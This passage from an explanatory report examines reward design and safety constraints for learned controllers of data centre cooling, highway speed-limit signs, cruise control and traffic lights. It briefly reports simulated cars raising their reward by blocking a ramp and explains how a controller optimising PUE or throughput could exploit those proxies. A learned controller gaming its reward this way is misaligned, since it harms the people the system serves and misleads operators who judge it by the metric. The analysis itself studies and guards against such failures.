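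Luo and colleagues also found it hard to turn the observation constraints into penalties, because small breaches were acceptable but it was difficult to get anyone to specify how large the penalty for them should be. This is one reason the controller filters out actions instead of subtracting penalties from the reward.

Limits that are reasonable separately can conflict. Suppose each running chiller needs at least 800 gallons a minute and the total flow must stay below 1,500. No setting satisfies both limits when two chillers are running. In the real plants, the controller sometimes had no permitted action left, and control went back to the old rules. The researchers then had to work out with Trane which limits conflicted and which ones the building needed.

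They found other unnecessary limits by comparing the two controllers' decisions. Several times, the old controller took an action that the learned controller would also have taken if its constraints had allowed it. Some observation limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The excess constraints wasted energy, but they left evidence that engineers could investigate. A missing constraint would have been harder to notice, because the controller would have kept running normally.

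Another problem was that the predictions often did not change at all when the researchers changed the settings. The historical data came from fixed rules that had kept many settings the same, so a network could predict energy use well from the weather and the heat load alone. The simulated hotel described earlier had a related problem with records of an existing controller.

Such a network scored well on the usual measures of forecasting error but was useless for choosing between settings, because it predicted the same result for all of them. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, identifies a related gap in the research, which is that researchers report how accurate their forecasts are but rarely how much energy those forecasts save.

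To find the problem, Luo and colleagues tested whether the networks had learned the effects of actions. With cooling experts, they listed a few dozen relationships that should hold, such as two chillers at low load using more power than one. They then changed one setting at a time and checked whether the predictions moved as expected. This test became their main criterion for deploying a new model, even when its forecasting error was larger.

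To fix the problem, the researchers removed inputs that led the networks to give too little weight to the settings. They also trained the networks only on data collected while the learned controller was running, although the old rules had supplied about ten times as much. The tests were too short to show how much each change helped.

### What each saving is a percentage of

The best-known result comes from Google. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Their neural networks predicted a data centre's power usage effectiveness, or PUE, which is its total energy use divided by the energy use of its computing equipment. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended settings would keep the data centre within its operating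 limits. Human operators then reviewed and carried out the recommendations.

A data centre with a PUE of 1.20 uses 0.20 kWh on cooling, power conversion and other overhead for every kilowatt-hour used for computing. Evans and Gao calculated that their 40% cut in cooling energy equalled a 15% cut in overhead. At a PUE of 1.20, this would reduce overhead from 0.20 to 0.17 kWh and total energy use by 2.5%. The same improvement can therefore be reported as 40%, 15% or 2.5%. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that later researchers criticised the 40% result as hard to reproduce.

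In 2018, Google gave the software direct control of the cooling. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes a system that adjusts the equipment every five minutes and saves about 30% on average, presumably of cooling energy. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 40%, which was a maximum. Google had also restricted the new system to a narrower range of settings for safety. The system discards low-confidence actions and checks the rest against the operators' limits. Software at the data centre then checks them again, and operators can return to the old rules at any time.

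Google's system is learned optimisation whether it uses reinforcement learning or predictive control. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count it as confirmed reinforcement learning because it might be predictive control, but Luo and colleagues describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's.

Meta's data centres cool with outside air, adding water when the air is too hot or too dry. Its learned policy sets only how much air the supply fans deliver. Meta trained the policy in a simulator, a physics-based model of the building that predicts the effects of different airflows. The simulations start from real past conditions and can also cover weather that the site has not yet experienced. In a live pilot that began in 2021, the policy reduced supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% in one region, and temperatures stayed within limits.

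Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked without a simulator. They trained a policy on 15 to 20 months of records from two server rooms in a large Chinese data centre, then ran it there for over 2,000 hours in total during 2024. The policy controlled the fans and water valves of the units that blow cold air into the rooms. Its reward was

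r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)) − β₃ Σ o − β₄ Σ ln(1 + exp(L − ρ′)).

Here f is a unit's fan speed, cubed because fan power rises with the cube of speed, and o is its valve opening. T is a temperature in a cold aisle, the corridor from which servers draw air, and L is the temperature of the air leaving a unit. ρ and ρ′ are the limits on these temperatures. The β values are weights, and r₀ is a constant that keeps the reward positive.

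The logarithmic terms are close to zero when a temperature is well below its limit, reach 0.69 at the limit, and then rise by nearly one for each further degree. The temperature limits are therefore penalties here rather than constraints, but the researchers observed no breach of them in the data centre.

The reported savings of 14 to 21% are reductions in the ratio of the air units' energy use to the servers'. In one room under conventional control, the units drew about 37 kW and the servers about 617 kW, a ratio of 6.0%. When the policy ran all the units, they drew 30 kW and the servers 620 kW, a ratio of 4.9%. The ratio fell by a fifth, but the saving was only about 1% of the servers' power. The largest savings also come from comparing the policy's runs in late October and November with conventional control in May.

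The ratio leaves out the chillers and towers that supply the cold water. The policy may have shifted work to the chillers, because it tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider. Zhan and colleagues compared conditions before and after the policy took over and found no noticeable change in water pump speed or incoming water temperature. Measuring the chillers' electricity use would have been a more direct test.

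The company account *5 AI Principles for Data Center Efficiency* (Benitez, 2026) describes a new reinforcement-learning system at Equinix, a data centre operator. It reports that the system saved 900 MWh a year in Frankfurt, an average of about 100 kW, and improved annual PUE by 10% at a site in Singapore. A gateway blocks any recommendation that would take the site outside safe limits and reports the rejection to the model, which can then learn to avoid similar recommendations.

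FLUIX AI (2026), a start-up, gave its software direct control of cooling at TenHats, a data centre in Knoxville, Tennessee. PUE fell from 1.36 to 1.27, a 6.6% cut in PUE but a 25% cut in overhead. The company used a model to estimate the saving at about 17 kW. If both figures describe the same conditions, the servers were drawing only about 190 kW, far below the site's 2 MW capacity. The company's projection of up to 130 kW of spare power at full load is therefore a large extrapolation. The company plans to test full loads at other sites, and TenHats has kept the system running.

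NTT's *AI in action saving energy cutting costs and keeping data centers cool* reports that another live system cut chiller energy use by 19.1% in its first few months. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* describes a further trial that was due to start in July 2026.

| Live system | Reported reduction | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 9% and 13% | Chiller plant energy |
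| Evans and Gao | Up to 40% | Cooling energy |
| DeepMind | About 30% | Presumably cooling energy |
| Meta | 20% and 4% | Supply-fan energy and water use |
| Zhan and colleagues | 14–21% | Air-unit energy relative to server energy |
| FLUIX AI | 6.6% | PUE |
| NTT | 19.1% | Chiller energy, at the outdoor temperatures so far |

These figures cannot be used to rank the systems because they measure different things against different reference controllers. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) also warns that the figures may be a poor guide to what operators could save at their own sites.

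Simulated savings need even more caution. *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (Tkacik, 2026) describes Penn State software whose agent trains in a virtual data centre. *LC-Opt* (2025), a set of simulated liquid-cooling tasks, shows why energy savings need to be judged alongside temperature control. One learned controller cut the average cooling power for the servers by 13%, but kept temperatures in the ideal range only 65% of the time, compared with 77% for the reference rules. When the controller could also adjust the valves, it matched the rules on temperature, but the saving fell to 10%.

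### When PUE improves but energy use rises

The data centre industry adopted PUE in 2007 as its main measure of efficiency. The global average fell from 2.5 in that year to 1.59 in 2020, according to Clement, Burdett and colleagues (2022), in *Is Hot IT a False Economy?* But PUE has a flaw that matters more when a controller optimises it, as Google's 2016 system did. It can be written as

PUE = total power / computing power = 1 + overhead / computing power.

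PUE therefore improves when overhead falls, but also when the computing equipment uses more power for any reason. Servers usually contain their own fans, which count as computing equipment. Suppose that an operator saves cooling energy by letting a server room get warmer, and the server fans speed up in response:

| | Cooler room | Warmer room |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling and other overhead | 200 kW | 170 kW |
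| Computing equipment, including fans | 1,000 kW | 1,040 kW |
| Total power | 1,200 kW | 1,210 kW |
| PUE | 1.20 | 1.16 |

The servers do no more computing than before. The fans use an extra 40 kW, which is 10 kW more than the operator saves on overhead, but PUE still improves. If the fans had used only an extra 20 kW, the warmer room would have saved energy, and PUE would also have improved. An operator who looked only at PUE could not tell whether the warmer room had reduced or increased total energy use.

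ENERGY STAR's *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use*, guidance from a US government efficiency programme, gives a similar example. An operator raises the temperature of the air entering the servers from 79°F to 84°F. Cooling energy falls by 10%, but the computing equipment uses 20% more energy, so total energy use rises by 8% while PUE improves.

Measurements suggest a smaller effect. Clement and colleagues tested six server configurations in a wind tunnel and found that power use rose by 2 to 6% when the incoming air warmed from 20–23°C to 27–30°C. The 4% increase in the table above is in the middle of this range. The servers computed no faster in warmer air, but some fans ran 25 to 50% faster, and a fan running 50% faster needs about 3.4 times as much power. Warmer chips can also waste more power through leakage current, although the heat barely affected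 one newer, low-power server.

The cooling system determines whether warmer air saves energy overall. Clement and colleagues applied their measurements to a simulated data centre in London. With air conditioners that cool the air directly with refrigerant, the servers' extra power use often cancelled out the saving on cooling. With water chillers, raising the temperature from 21.6°C to 28.6°C always reduced total energy use. Relying on PUE can therefore lead to the right decision at one site and the wrong one at another.

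The problem also affects liquid cooling. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) modelled servers with water-cooled AI chips. Warmer water needs less energy to cool, but it increases leakage current in the chips. With evaporative cooling, total energy use was lowest when the water entered the racks at 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco. The cooling overhead per unit of server energy kept falling above those temperatures, so a controller rewarded for low PUE would make the water too warm in both cities.

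PUE can also make a real improvement look like a failure. Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Eliminates Server Fans, Despite PUE Hit* describes a data centre module in which large air handlers replaced the fans inside the servers. Total energy use fell, but PUE got worse. For example, if a site with the cooler room's figures removes 60 kW of server fans and adds 20 kW to its air handlers, total power falls from 1,200 to 1,160 kW, but PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.23.

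Counting server fans as overhead would fix the problem in both fan examples, but it would miss the leakage current inside the chips. A better objective is total energy use for a given amount of computing. This can be hard to apply where a data centre rents space to other companies, because the operator may not know how much computing those companies' servers do.

None of these live trials reported a controller that exploited the flaw in PUE, and temperature limits restrict how far one could. Zhan and colleagues' ratio also has server energy in the denominator, but their policy made the cold aisles slightly cooler, so warmer air does not explain its savings. Meta's case is less clear because its policy supplies less air. Clement and colleagues found that servers used 2 to 4% less power when higher air pressure in the room helped to push air through them. Reducing the supply could therefore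 make the server fans work harder, and Meta published savings only for the building's supply fans.

### Water as a displaced cost

Evaporative cooling can save a great deal of electricity, but it uses water that other people may need. Neither PUE nor the reward that Luo and colleagues used includes this water. A controller that saves electricity by evaporating more water therefore shifts harm onto the people who share the water supply. Zhang and colleagues cite Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, which used 355 million gallons of water in 2021, or 29% of the city's total consumption.

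In one model, evaporative cooling used 0.38 to 2.63 litres of water on site for each kilowatt-hour of computing, depending on the climate and the temperature of the cooling water. For servers that draw 10 MW all year, this comes to 33 million to 230 million litres. Dry coolers, which work like car radiators, use no water on site.

Saving water does not always mean using more electricity. Dry cooling had a lower PUE than evaporative cooling in about three quarters of the combinations of climate and water temperature that Zhang and colleagues modelled, partly because they assumed that the evaporative system's spray pumps ran continuously. But evaporative cooling was more energy-efficient over a wider range of temperatures in dry climates, where water is more likely to be scarce.

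Some cooling equipment can run with or without spraying water, so the control settings also affect water use. When Zhang and colleagues raised the outdoor temperature threshold for spraying from 1°C to 20°C, median water use fell by 70%, from 1.21 to 0.37 litres per kilowatt-hour. A controller rewarded only for saving electricity would spray whenever this saved any power, however much water it used.

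Electricity and water use can also fall together. In hot, dry weather, Meta's policy reduces both because the site blows less air and so has less to cool with water. Luo and colleagues reported only energy savings for their controller, and its effect on water use is less clear. It made the cooling towers work harder, but more efficient chillers also add less heat for the towers to remove.

Engineers could add water to the reward:

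r = −(energy used) − w × (litres evaporated).

Meters can measure water as easily as electricity, but somebody has to choose w, the amount of electricity worth using to save a litre of water. The right value depends on the place, the season and whether the total includes water used by power stations. A data centre that evaporates less water on site but draws more electricity may increase water use at those power stations, which Zhang and colleagues left out of their model.

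Zhang and colleagues recommend that data centre standards cover water use as well as PUE, with requirements that vary by climate. They also want places with limited municipal water supplies to prioritise dry or hybrid cooling. An operator could instead base w on its water bill, but w would then be too low wherever the price of water does not reflect its scarcity.

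## Highway speed limits and traffic smoothing

Variable speed limits are harder to judge than a cooling plant's energy savings, which an electricity meter shows within minutes. The limits are mainly meant to prevent crashes, which are too rare to give a controller regular feedback. Engineers near Nashville, Tennessee, therefore trained a controller on measures of how well its signs warn drivers, and looked at crashes afterwards.

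### Sixty-seven signs on Interstate 24

Electronic signs above a highway can lower the speed limit when traffic slows. If fast drivers meet the back of a queue without warning, they have to brake hard and may hit the car in front. A series of falling limits gives them time to slow down.

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment...* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system on Interstate 24, which carries about 160,000 vehicles a day. Its 67 signs stand about half a mile apart and cover 17 miles in both directions. The state turned them on in June 2023, using hand-written rules to set the limits. A learned policy took over on 8 March 2024 and updates the limits every 30 seconds.

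Each sign has its own controller, but all 67 share one policy. A controller observes five numbers:

- the average traffic speed at its own roadside sensor
- the occupancy there, meaning how much of the time vehicles are in front of the sensor
- the speed at the next sign upstream, where the traffic is coming from
- the occupancy at that upstream sign
- the limit just chosen for the next sign downstream, where the traffic is going

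It then chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.

The researchers trained the policy in a simulator, on a seven-mile stretch with eight signs where cars merging from a ramp caused a queue. They assumed that only 5% of drivers would obey the signs, although these drivers would also slow the cars behind them. They tested the policy on a simulated 17-mile stretch with 34 signs before moving it to the real highway.

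### What each part of the reward prevents

Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023), in *MARVEL*, set out the reward that the team later used for the highway:

r = 0.2 × adaptability + 0.3 × safety + 0.5 × mobility

The adaptability term is −10 when traffic at the sign is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30. Otherwise it is zero. This penalty discourages the controller from showing 70 above a traffic jam. One version of the algorithm did not learn this in simulation, and its signs kept showing the maximum limit where nobody could drive that fast.

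The safety term compares each sign with the next one downstream. If a sign's limit is more than 10 mph above the next sign's, the term is −2 for every 10 mph of difference, so a sign showing 60 before one showing 30 scores −6. Most acceptable combinations earn a bonus. The term discourages sudden drops, but a row of signs all showing 70 would satisfy it. The adaptability term pushes the signs at the queue down to 30.

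The mobility term rewards fast traffic:

mobility = (e^(v/70) − 1) / (e − 1)

Here v is the measured speed in miles per hour, capped at 70. The term is 0 when traffic is stationary, about 0.38 at 35 mph and 1 at 70 mph. It discourages the controller from slowing drivers without a good reason.

None of the three terms counts crashes. The reward treats accurate signs and gradual reductions as a proxy for safety.

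### Ruling out forbidden limits

US standards for road signs allow the limit to drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next as drivers approach slow traffic, so drivers may see 70, 60 and 50, but not 70, 50 and 30. The safety term penalises breaches of this rule, but the policy assigns a probability to each limit and draws one at random, so the penalty can make a breach unlikely but not impossible. Without further protection, the policy averaged between zero and two breaches per three-hour simulation, depending on the scenario.

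The researchers therefore added action masking, which removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses:

1. The software starts with the sign furthest downstream, which can show any of the five limits.
2. It moves to the next sign upstream and adds 10 mph to the limit chosen for the sign downstream.
3. It removes every option above that total.
4. The policy chooses from the remaining options, and the software moves on to the next sign.

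If the downstream sign shows 30, for example, the software removes 50, 60 and 70, and the policy chooses between 30 and 40. The signs therefore need about two miles to step down from 70 to 30. The rule does not restrict how quickly limits rise again after a queue. Because 30 is always permitted, the policy always has an option, unlike the cooling controller, which sometimes had none when its constraints conflicted. In simulation, masking eliminated the breaches and hardly changed queues or speed variation.

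Three safety guards then adjust the limits the policy chooses. The first keeps each limit close to the actual traffic speed, because the traffic managers want limits they can easily explain to drivers. If the policy chooses 30 mph while traffic is moving at 47, the guard changes the limit to 50, or to the highest value that the step-down rule allows. If the policy chooses 70 on a crowded road, the guard replaces it with the measured speed, rounded up to the next ten. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this guard prevents more unusual strategies for breaking up traffic waves. The guard also makes it harder for the policy to raise its reward by holding some drivers back, as the simulated cars did when they blocked a ramp.

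The second guard applies local maximum speed limits. The policy was trained as if the maximum were 70 mph everywhere, but some stretches have a limit of 55 or 65 mph, and managers can set lower limits during roadworks.

The third guard prevents a sign from showing a higher limit than both of its neighbours. If drivers would see 30, 60 and then 50, it lowers the 60 to 50, the higher of the two neighbouring limits. In an earlier description, *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the guard uses the lower neighbouring limit instead, so the 60 would become 30.

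### Overrides and warnings on the real highway

The system made about 35 million decisions in its first six months. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy controlled the signs without an override up to 98% of the time, excluding signs with lower local maximums. When those signs are included, its choices took effect 81% of the time westbound and 87% eastbound.

Most of these extra overrides are harmless, since they only reduce a limit of 70 to the local maximum when traffic is light. During rush hour, even at signs with the ordinary maximum, the guards changed 7% of decisions westbound and 13.5% eastbound, mostly to match the traffic speed. All these figures exclude masking.

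The best evidence for the learned policy comes from comparing its warnings with those of the old rules. The researchers used data from 276 cameras along about four miles of the highway to reconstruct journeys on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. Whenever a car's speed fell below 30 mph between two signs, they checked whether the sign it had just passed showed 30. They also ran the old rules on the same traffic without using them to control the signs.

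The learned policy correctly warned of 88.6% of slowdowns, compared with 74.4% for the rules, and had about the same rate of false warnings. When a crash or other unusual event caused congestion, the policy responded in less than a minute on average, while the rules took just over two minutes.

The result depended heavily on data quality. When the researchers judged the policy with the same radar sensors that supplied its inputs, it appeared to give correct warnings 98% of the time. More detailed camera data revealed slowdowns that the radar had averaged out. Feeding camera data to the policy raised its true success rate from 88.6% to 94%, so coarse measurements accounted for nearly half of the missed warnings.

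### The reported 26% fall in crashes

Zhang and colleagues also report that the speed-limit system reduced the crash rate by 26%. They compared the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after, and counted a sign as active when it showed a limit below its maximum. For the earlier year, they ran old traffic data through the algorithm to work out when the signs would have been active.

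| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26% matches the sum of the 14% fall and the 12% rise. Total crashes hardly changed while traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 6%.

Comparing active and inactive periods is reasonable in principle, because a sign at its maximum limit gives no warning. The 12% rise might show what would have happened without the system, but only if the earlier crashes were sorted correctly, and the old traffic data may not have been accurate enough for that. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, found that the radar detectors used before the spring 2023 upgrade often reported speeds that were much too high or too low.

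The comparison is even weaker evidence about the value of learning, because the learned policy controlled the signs for less than four months of the second year and the old rules controlled them for the rest. Other places have also seen large falls in crashes after introducing variable limits. Zhang and colleagues cite an 18% reduction in injury crashes in Belgium that came years before their own system, which they describe as the first of its kind on a real highway. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports a 22% reduction in fatal and injury crash rates in Virginia.

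Engineers could isolate the effect of learning by alternating the two controllers from day to day, as in the cooling trials. But with about 16 crashes a month while the signs are active, they might need more than eight years to distinguish a 10% difference from chance. Warnings are much more frequent, so they are a more practical measure for comparing controllers, provided that better warnings lead to fewer crashes.

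### Later evaluations disagree about delay

The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) compares the 18 months after the signs went live with a longer period before. Primary crashes fell by 7% and rear-end collisions by 10%. Fatal collisions fell by 11%, but only from nine a year to eight. The headline of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the AI-based system with a 14% reduction in crashes, but this is the same fall from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, most of which happened under the old rules.

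Gu and Han used crash trends on three other highways around Nashville to estimate how many crashes would have happened without the signs. They expected 1,314 rear-end crashes over two years, but only 1,130 occurred, a reduction of 14%. Crashes that only damaged property were 3.8% below the estimate. This method is stronger than a before-and-after comparison because it accounts for changes that affected the whole region.

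Gu and Han's crash counts are less reassuring because they conflict. One table shows total crashes on the highway falling by about 15% from the two years before the signs to the two years after, while another shows them rising by about 3%. Gu and Han warn that Tennessee's crash databases differ in ways that nobody has fully reconciled.

The evaluations also disagree about whether the signs saved drivers time. The Tennessee Department of Transportation found almost no change in travel times despite 8% more traffic. It counted reduced delay as a benefit and calculated that the project would return $4.98 for every dollar spent. Gu and Han found that the typical rush-hour delay per mile rose by 41% westbound and about 9% eastbound. They therefore did not count reduced delay as a benefit and estimated a return of $1.13 per dollar, although they also assumed a shorter project life and a higher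 discount rate.

More traffic probably caused some of the extra delay, and westbound journeys were already getting longer before the signs went live. But Gu and Han also suspect that the signs slow traffic too early and for too long. Rush-hour congestion now starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts 30 to 60 minutes longer.

There had been some signs of this in the simulations. When 5% of drivers complied with the variable speed limits, the longest queue was 50% longer under the old rules than with no variable limits, and 29% longer under the learned policy. The learned policy therefore shortened the queue by only 14% compared with the old rules. Zhang and colleagues reported a 58.6% improvement in traffic flow over the old rules, but in a scenario where half of drivers complied.

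*Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) estimates that ideal speed limits could have removed 58.5% of the delay on a 3.5-mile stretch of the same highway. That estimate comes from a traffic model, and the requirement to match current speeds would restrict any real controller trying to achieve it.

Drivers also have to follow the limits. Gu and Han found high compliance in the slow lane and much lower compliance in the fast lane, especially among morning commuters driving into Nashville. They recommend more enforcement during congestion.

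### Cars that smooth the traffic behind them

Another approach is to control some of the cars directly. When one driver brakes in dense traffic, each driver behind brakes a little harder than the one in front, until cars further back have to stop. The resulting stop-and-go wave moves backwards along the road and wastes fuel. A car that leaves a larger gap can slow down gently and absorb some of the wave.

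In November 2022, researchers drove 100 cars with learned controllers on Interstate 24, in what Zhang and colleagues describe as the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic. Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) explain how they designed a learned cruise control for the same highway in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their results come from simulation, so they show how the controller's reward works but do not measure what the 100 cars achieved.

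The controller sets the car's acceleration. Its reward is

r = −0.06 × E − 0.02 × a² − 0.6 × G − 0.005 × h/v.

E is the average rate of fuel use of the controlled car and the 24 cars behind it. Including the cars behind matters because a controller rewarded only for its own car's fuel use could save fuel in ways that make them use more. The second term penalises sharp acceleration and braking, where a is the acceleration.

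The last two terms keep the gap to the car in front acceptable. Without them, the controller could save fuel by stopping or by falling far behind. G is 1 when the gap is outside a permitted range and 0 otherwise. When both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), the range is 30 to 180 metres. The final term discourages unnecessarily long gaps within that range by penalising the gap h divided by the car's speed v. It applies only when the gap exceeds 10 metres and the car is moving faster than 1 metre per second.

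A safety guard also stops the controller from leaving the range for long, braking hard if the gap becomes too short and accelerating if it becomes too long. The penalty trains the controller not to rely on the guard.

Drivers tend to change lanes into large gaps. The researchers trained the controller without lane changes, then tested it with a model of this behaviour fitted to data from Interstate 24. They replayed six recorded journeys, each with 200 simulated vehicles following the recorded car, and controlled 4% of those vehicles.

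Across the six journeys, fuel economy improved by an average of 11% without lane changes and 9% with them. The effect of lane changes varied widely, with the improvement falling from 17% to 8% on one journey but rising slightly on two others.

The largest improvement with lane changes was 15.4% more miles per gallon, or about 13% less fuel for the same distance. It came from the journey with the most stop-and-go traffic, and about 5% fewer cars got through. Allowing longer gaps saved more fuel but reduced the flow of traffic further. Drivers who moved into the gaps recovered some of that lost capacity but usually made the smoothing less effective. The reward does not directly include traffic flow, so the designers have to decide how much flow to give up when they set the gap penalties.

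The simulated savings also depend on how the researchers modelled human drivers and fuel use. They chose driver settings that made stop-and-go waves grow at speeds below 18 metres per second (40 mph), which gave the controller waves to smooth. They estimated fuel use with a model of one car, a Toyota RAV4, on a flat road.

Researchers can simulate the same journey with and without the controlled cars, but they cannot repeat a morning's traffic on a real highway. They therefore have to estimate how much fuel everyone would have used without those cars. Lichtlé and colleagues acknowledge that gathering results on real roads is difficult and will require more field tests.

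## City traffic lights and the choice of whose delay counts

A traffic light stops some people so that others can go, whereas a lower speed limit on a highway slows everyone who passes the sign. Whoever designs the light's controller therefore has to weigh one group's delay against another's.

A phase is a set of traffic movements that have a green light together, and a cycle is one run through all the phases. Many lights follow a fixed timetable based on old car counts, and others react when a detector senses a car. In Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, the engineer Aleksandar Stevanovic of the University of Pittsburgh estimates that only about 4 to 5% of signals in the United States adapt to traffic across several junctions. A learned controller can go further and decide every few seconds whether to keep the current phase or switch.

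### Four common rewards

Let q be the number of vehicles queuing in a lane and w the time a waiting vehicle has spent at the junction.

| Reward | Formula | How the controller raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Queue length | r = −Σ q, over the incoming lanes | Keeps few vehicles standing |
| Waiting time | r = −Σ w, over the waiting vehicles | Releases those that have waited longest |
| Throughput | r = vehicles that crossed since the last decision | Moves as many vehicles as possible |
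| Pressure | r = −\|Σ q_in − Σ q_out\| | Balances the queues before and after the junction |

The queue-length and waiting-time rewards treat long waits differently. Under the queue-length reward, a car adds 1 to the penalty for every second it stands, so one car that waits 120 seconds counts the same as four cars that wait 30 seconds each. Under the waiting-time reward, the penalty for each second grows the longer the car has waited, and a wait of T seconds adds about T²/2 in total. The single 120-second wait then adds 7,200, while the four 30-second waits add 1,800 altogether.

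Pressure discourages a controller from sending cars into a street that is already full. It is also the basis of MaxPressure, a simple rule that needs no learning and always gives the green light to the phase with the largest difference between the queues before and after the junction. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses MaxPressure as one of its reference controllers.

### A side street that never gets a green light

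Suppose, with invented numbers, that a green light lets through one car per second on a main road and one every two seconds on a side street. Each change of phase wastes five seconds. At rush hour, the main road always has a queue, and a car arrives on the side street every ten seconds.

For each second of green moved from the main road to the side street, one fewer car gets through on the main road and, on average, only half a car more gets through on the side street. A controller rewarded for throughput therefore keeps the main road green for the whole hour. So does one rewarded for short queues, since the main road's queue shrinks twice as fast. A controller rewarded for reducing waiting time would eventually give the side street a green light, because the waits there keep growing. MaxPressure would do so once the side street's queue was longer than the main road's. If 40 cars were queuing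 on the main road, the first driver on the side street would wait nearly seven minutes.

An engineer could add a constraint, but its effect depends on the wording. Suppose it limits each red light on the side street to 80 seconds and requires each green to last at least 10. The controller then gives the side street exactly 10 seconds of green, which is enough for five cars, although nine arrive in each 90-second cycle. If the constraint instead limits each side-street driver's wait to 80 seconds, the controller must clear the whole queue, which takes 20 seconds of green in every 100.

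| Objective | Main road, cars per hour | Side street, cars per hour | Total | Side queue after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput alone | 3,600 | 0 | 3,600 | 360 |
| Red light of at most 80 seconds | 2,800 | 200 | 3,000 | 160 |
| Wait of at most 80 seconds | 2,520 | 360 | 2,880 | 8 or fewer |

Under the first version of the constraint, a driver who joined the side street's queue at the end of the hour would wait another 48 minutes if nothing changed. The second version solves that problem, but 1,080 fewer cars get through on the main road so that 360 can leave the side street. In effect, the city counts one side-street driver as much as three on the main road. A limit of 120 seconds would lower this ratio to about 2.7, and a limit of 40 seconds would raise it to 4.

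The problem also disappears in light traffic. If only 2,160 cars an hour used the main road, there would be enough green time for everyone, and a controller rewarded for throughput would serve both streets. An engineer who tested it at midday would see nothing wrong, just as the merging road showed no problem when there were few cars on the highway.

### Who is missing from the count

All four rewards count vehicles, so a bus with 40 passengers counts the same as a car with only a driver. If the bus waits for 80 seconds, the queue reward falls by 80, although the passengers lose 3,200 seconds between them. Engineers can multiply each vehicle's wait by the number of people on board, but only if they know or can estimate that number.

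The formulas do not include pedestrians. At the junction above, they can cross the main road only while the side street has a green light. If the road is 18 metres wide and someone walks at 1.2 metres per second, crossing takes 15 seconds, so a 10-second green is too short. If the signals were set only to maximise throughput, pedestrians could never cross. A minimum crossing time is easy to add as a constraint, but waiting time is harder to include because a push button registers that somebody is waiting, not how many people are. Cyclists have a similar problem where detectors respond only to cars.

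None of the four rewards includes emissions either. Fewer stops mean less fuel burned while idling, but the gain may be small. Scientific American cites a Congressional Budget Office report that attributes only about 2% of US transport emissions to congestion. Driving faster also burns more fuel, and easier driving may encourage people to drive more.

Crashes are too rare at any one junction to train a controller, as they were on Interstate 24. In the simulator that Al Rafi and colleagues used to judge their controllers, cars make emergency stops instead of crashing, so the researchers counted near-crashes. If a car is d metres behind another and is closing the gap at v_f − v_l metres per second, the time to collision is

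TTC = d / (v_f − v_l),

and a value below 1.5 seconds counts as a conflict. A driver who is 6 metres behind and closing at 5 metres per second has 1.2 seconds left. The measure covers only rear-end conflicts. It leaves out cars that cross or merge into each other's paths, and the simulations contain no pedestrians to hit.

### Four gaps between training and the street

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi and colleagues tested how well learned controllers perform in conditions that differ from their training. They built ten road networks, each with one to 16 signals, from five places in the United States, Germany and China. They trained the controllers in one traffic simulator and then ran them in another that stood in for the real world, so all the results come from simulation.

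The researchers changed one part of the problem at a time:

- what the controller observes, for example by adding noise or disabling sensors
- what happens to its commands, for example by delaying them for 20 to 60 seconds
- how traffic moves, for example by making cars accelerate more slowly in snow
- what the objective counts, which is the reward gap

All four changes made the controllers perform worse. The researchers tried 18 remedies, and the only ones that worked across the networks were for problems with commands. For the other three changes, a remedy that helped on one network could worsen performance on another.

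In one severe failure, at a junction in Bullhead City, Arizona, the average journey under the learned controller rose from about two minutes to 39 when the sensors covered only the last 100 metres before the stop line. Under a fixed timetable, which needs no sensors, the journey took three minutes. Reconstructing the missing readings brought the learned controller back to within about ten seconds of its normal time.

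### Scoring well on a hidden objective

To create a reward gap, the researchers trained controllers on an ordinary reward and then judged them by a different one:

R = −Σ wᵢ φᵢ

Each φ is a quantity to be minimised, such as queue length, and each w is its weight. The researchers used four sets of weights.

| Objective | Weights |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Queue 1, delay 1, waiting 0.5 |
| Emissions | Queue 0.5, carbon dioxide 2 |
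| Fairness | Queue 0.5, waiting 1, difference in cars served 2 |
| Safety | Queue 0.5, near-crashes 2 |

Al Rafi and colleagues found no existing method for closing this gap, so they built three from standard components. All three receive one total score for each simulated hour of traffic, but not the weights.

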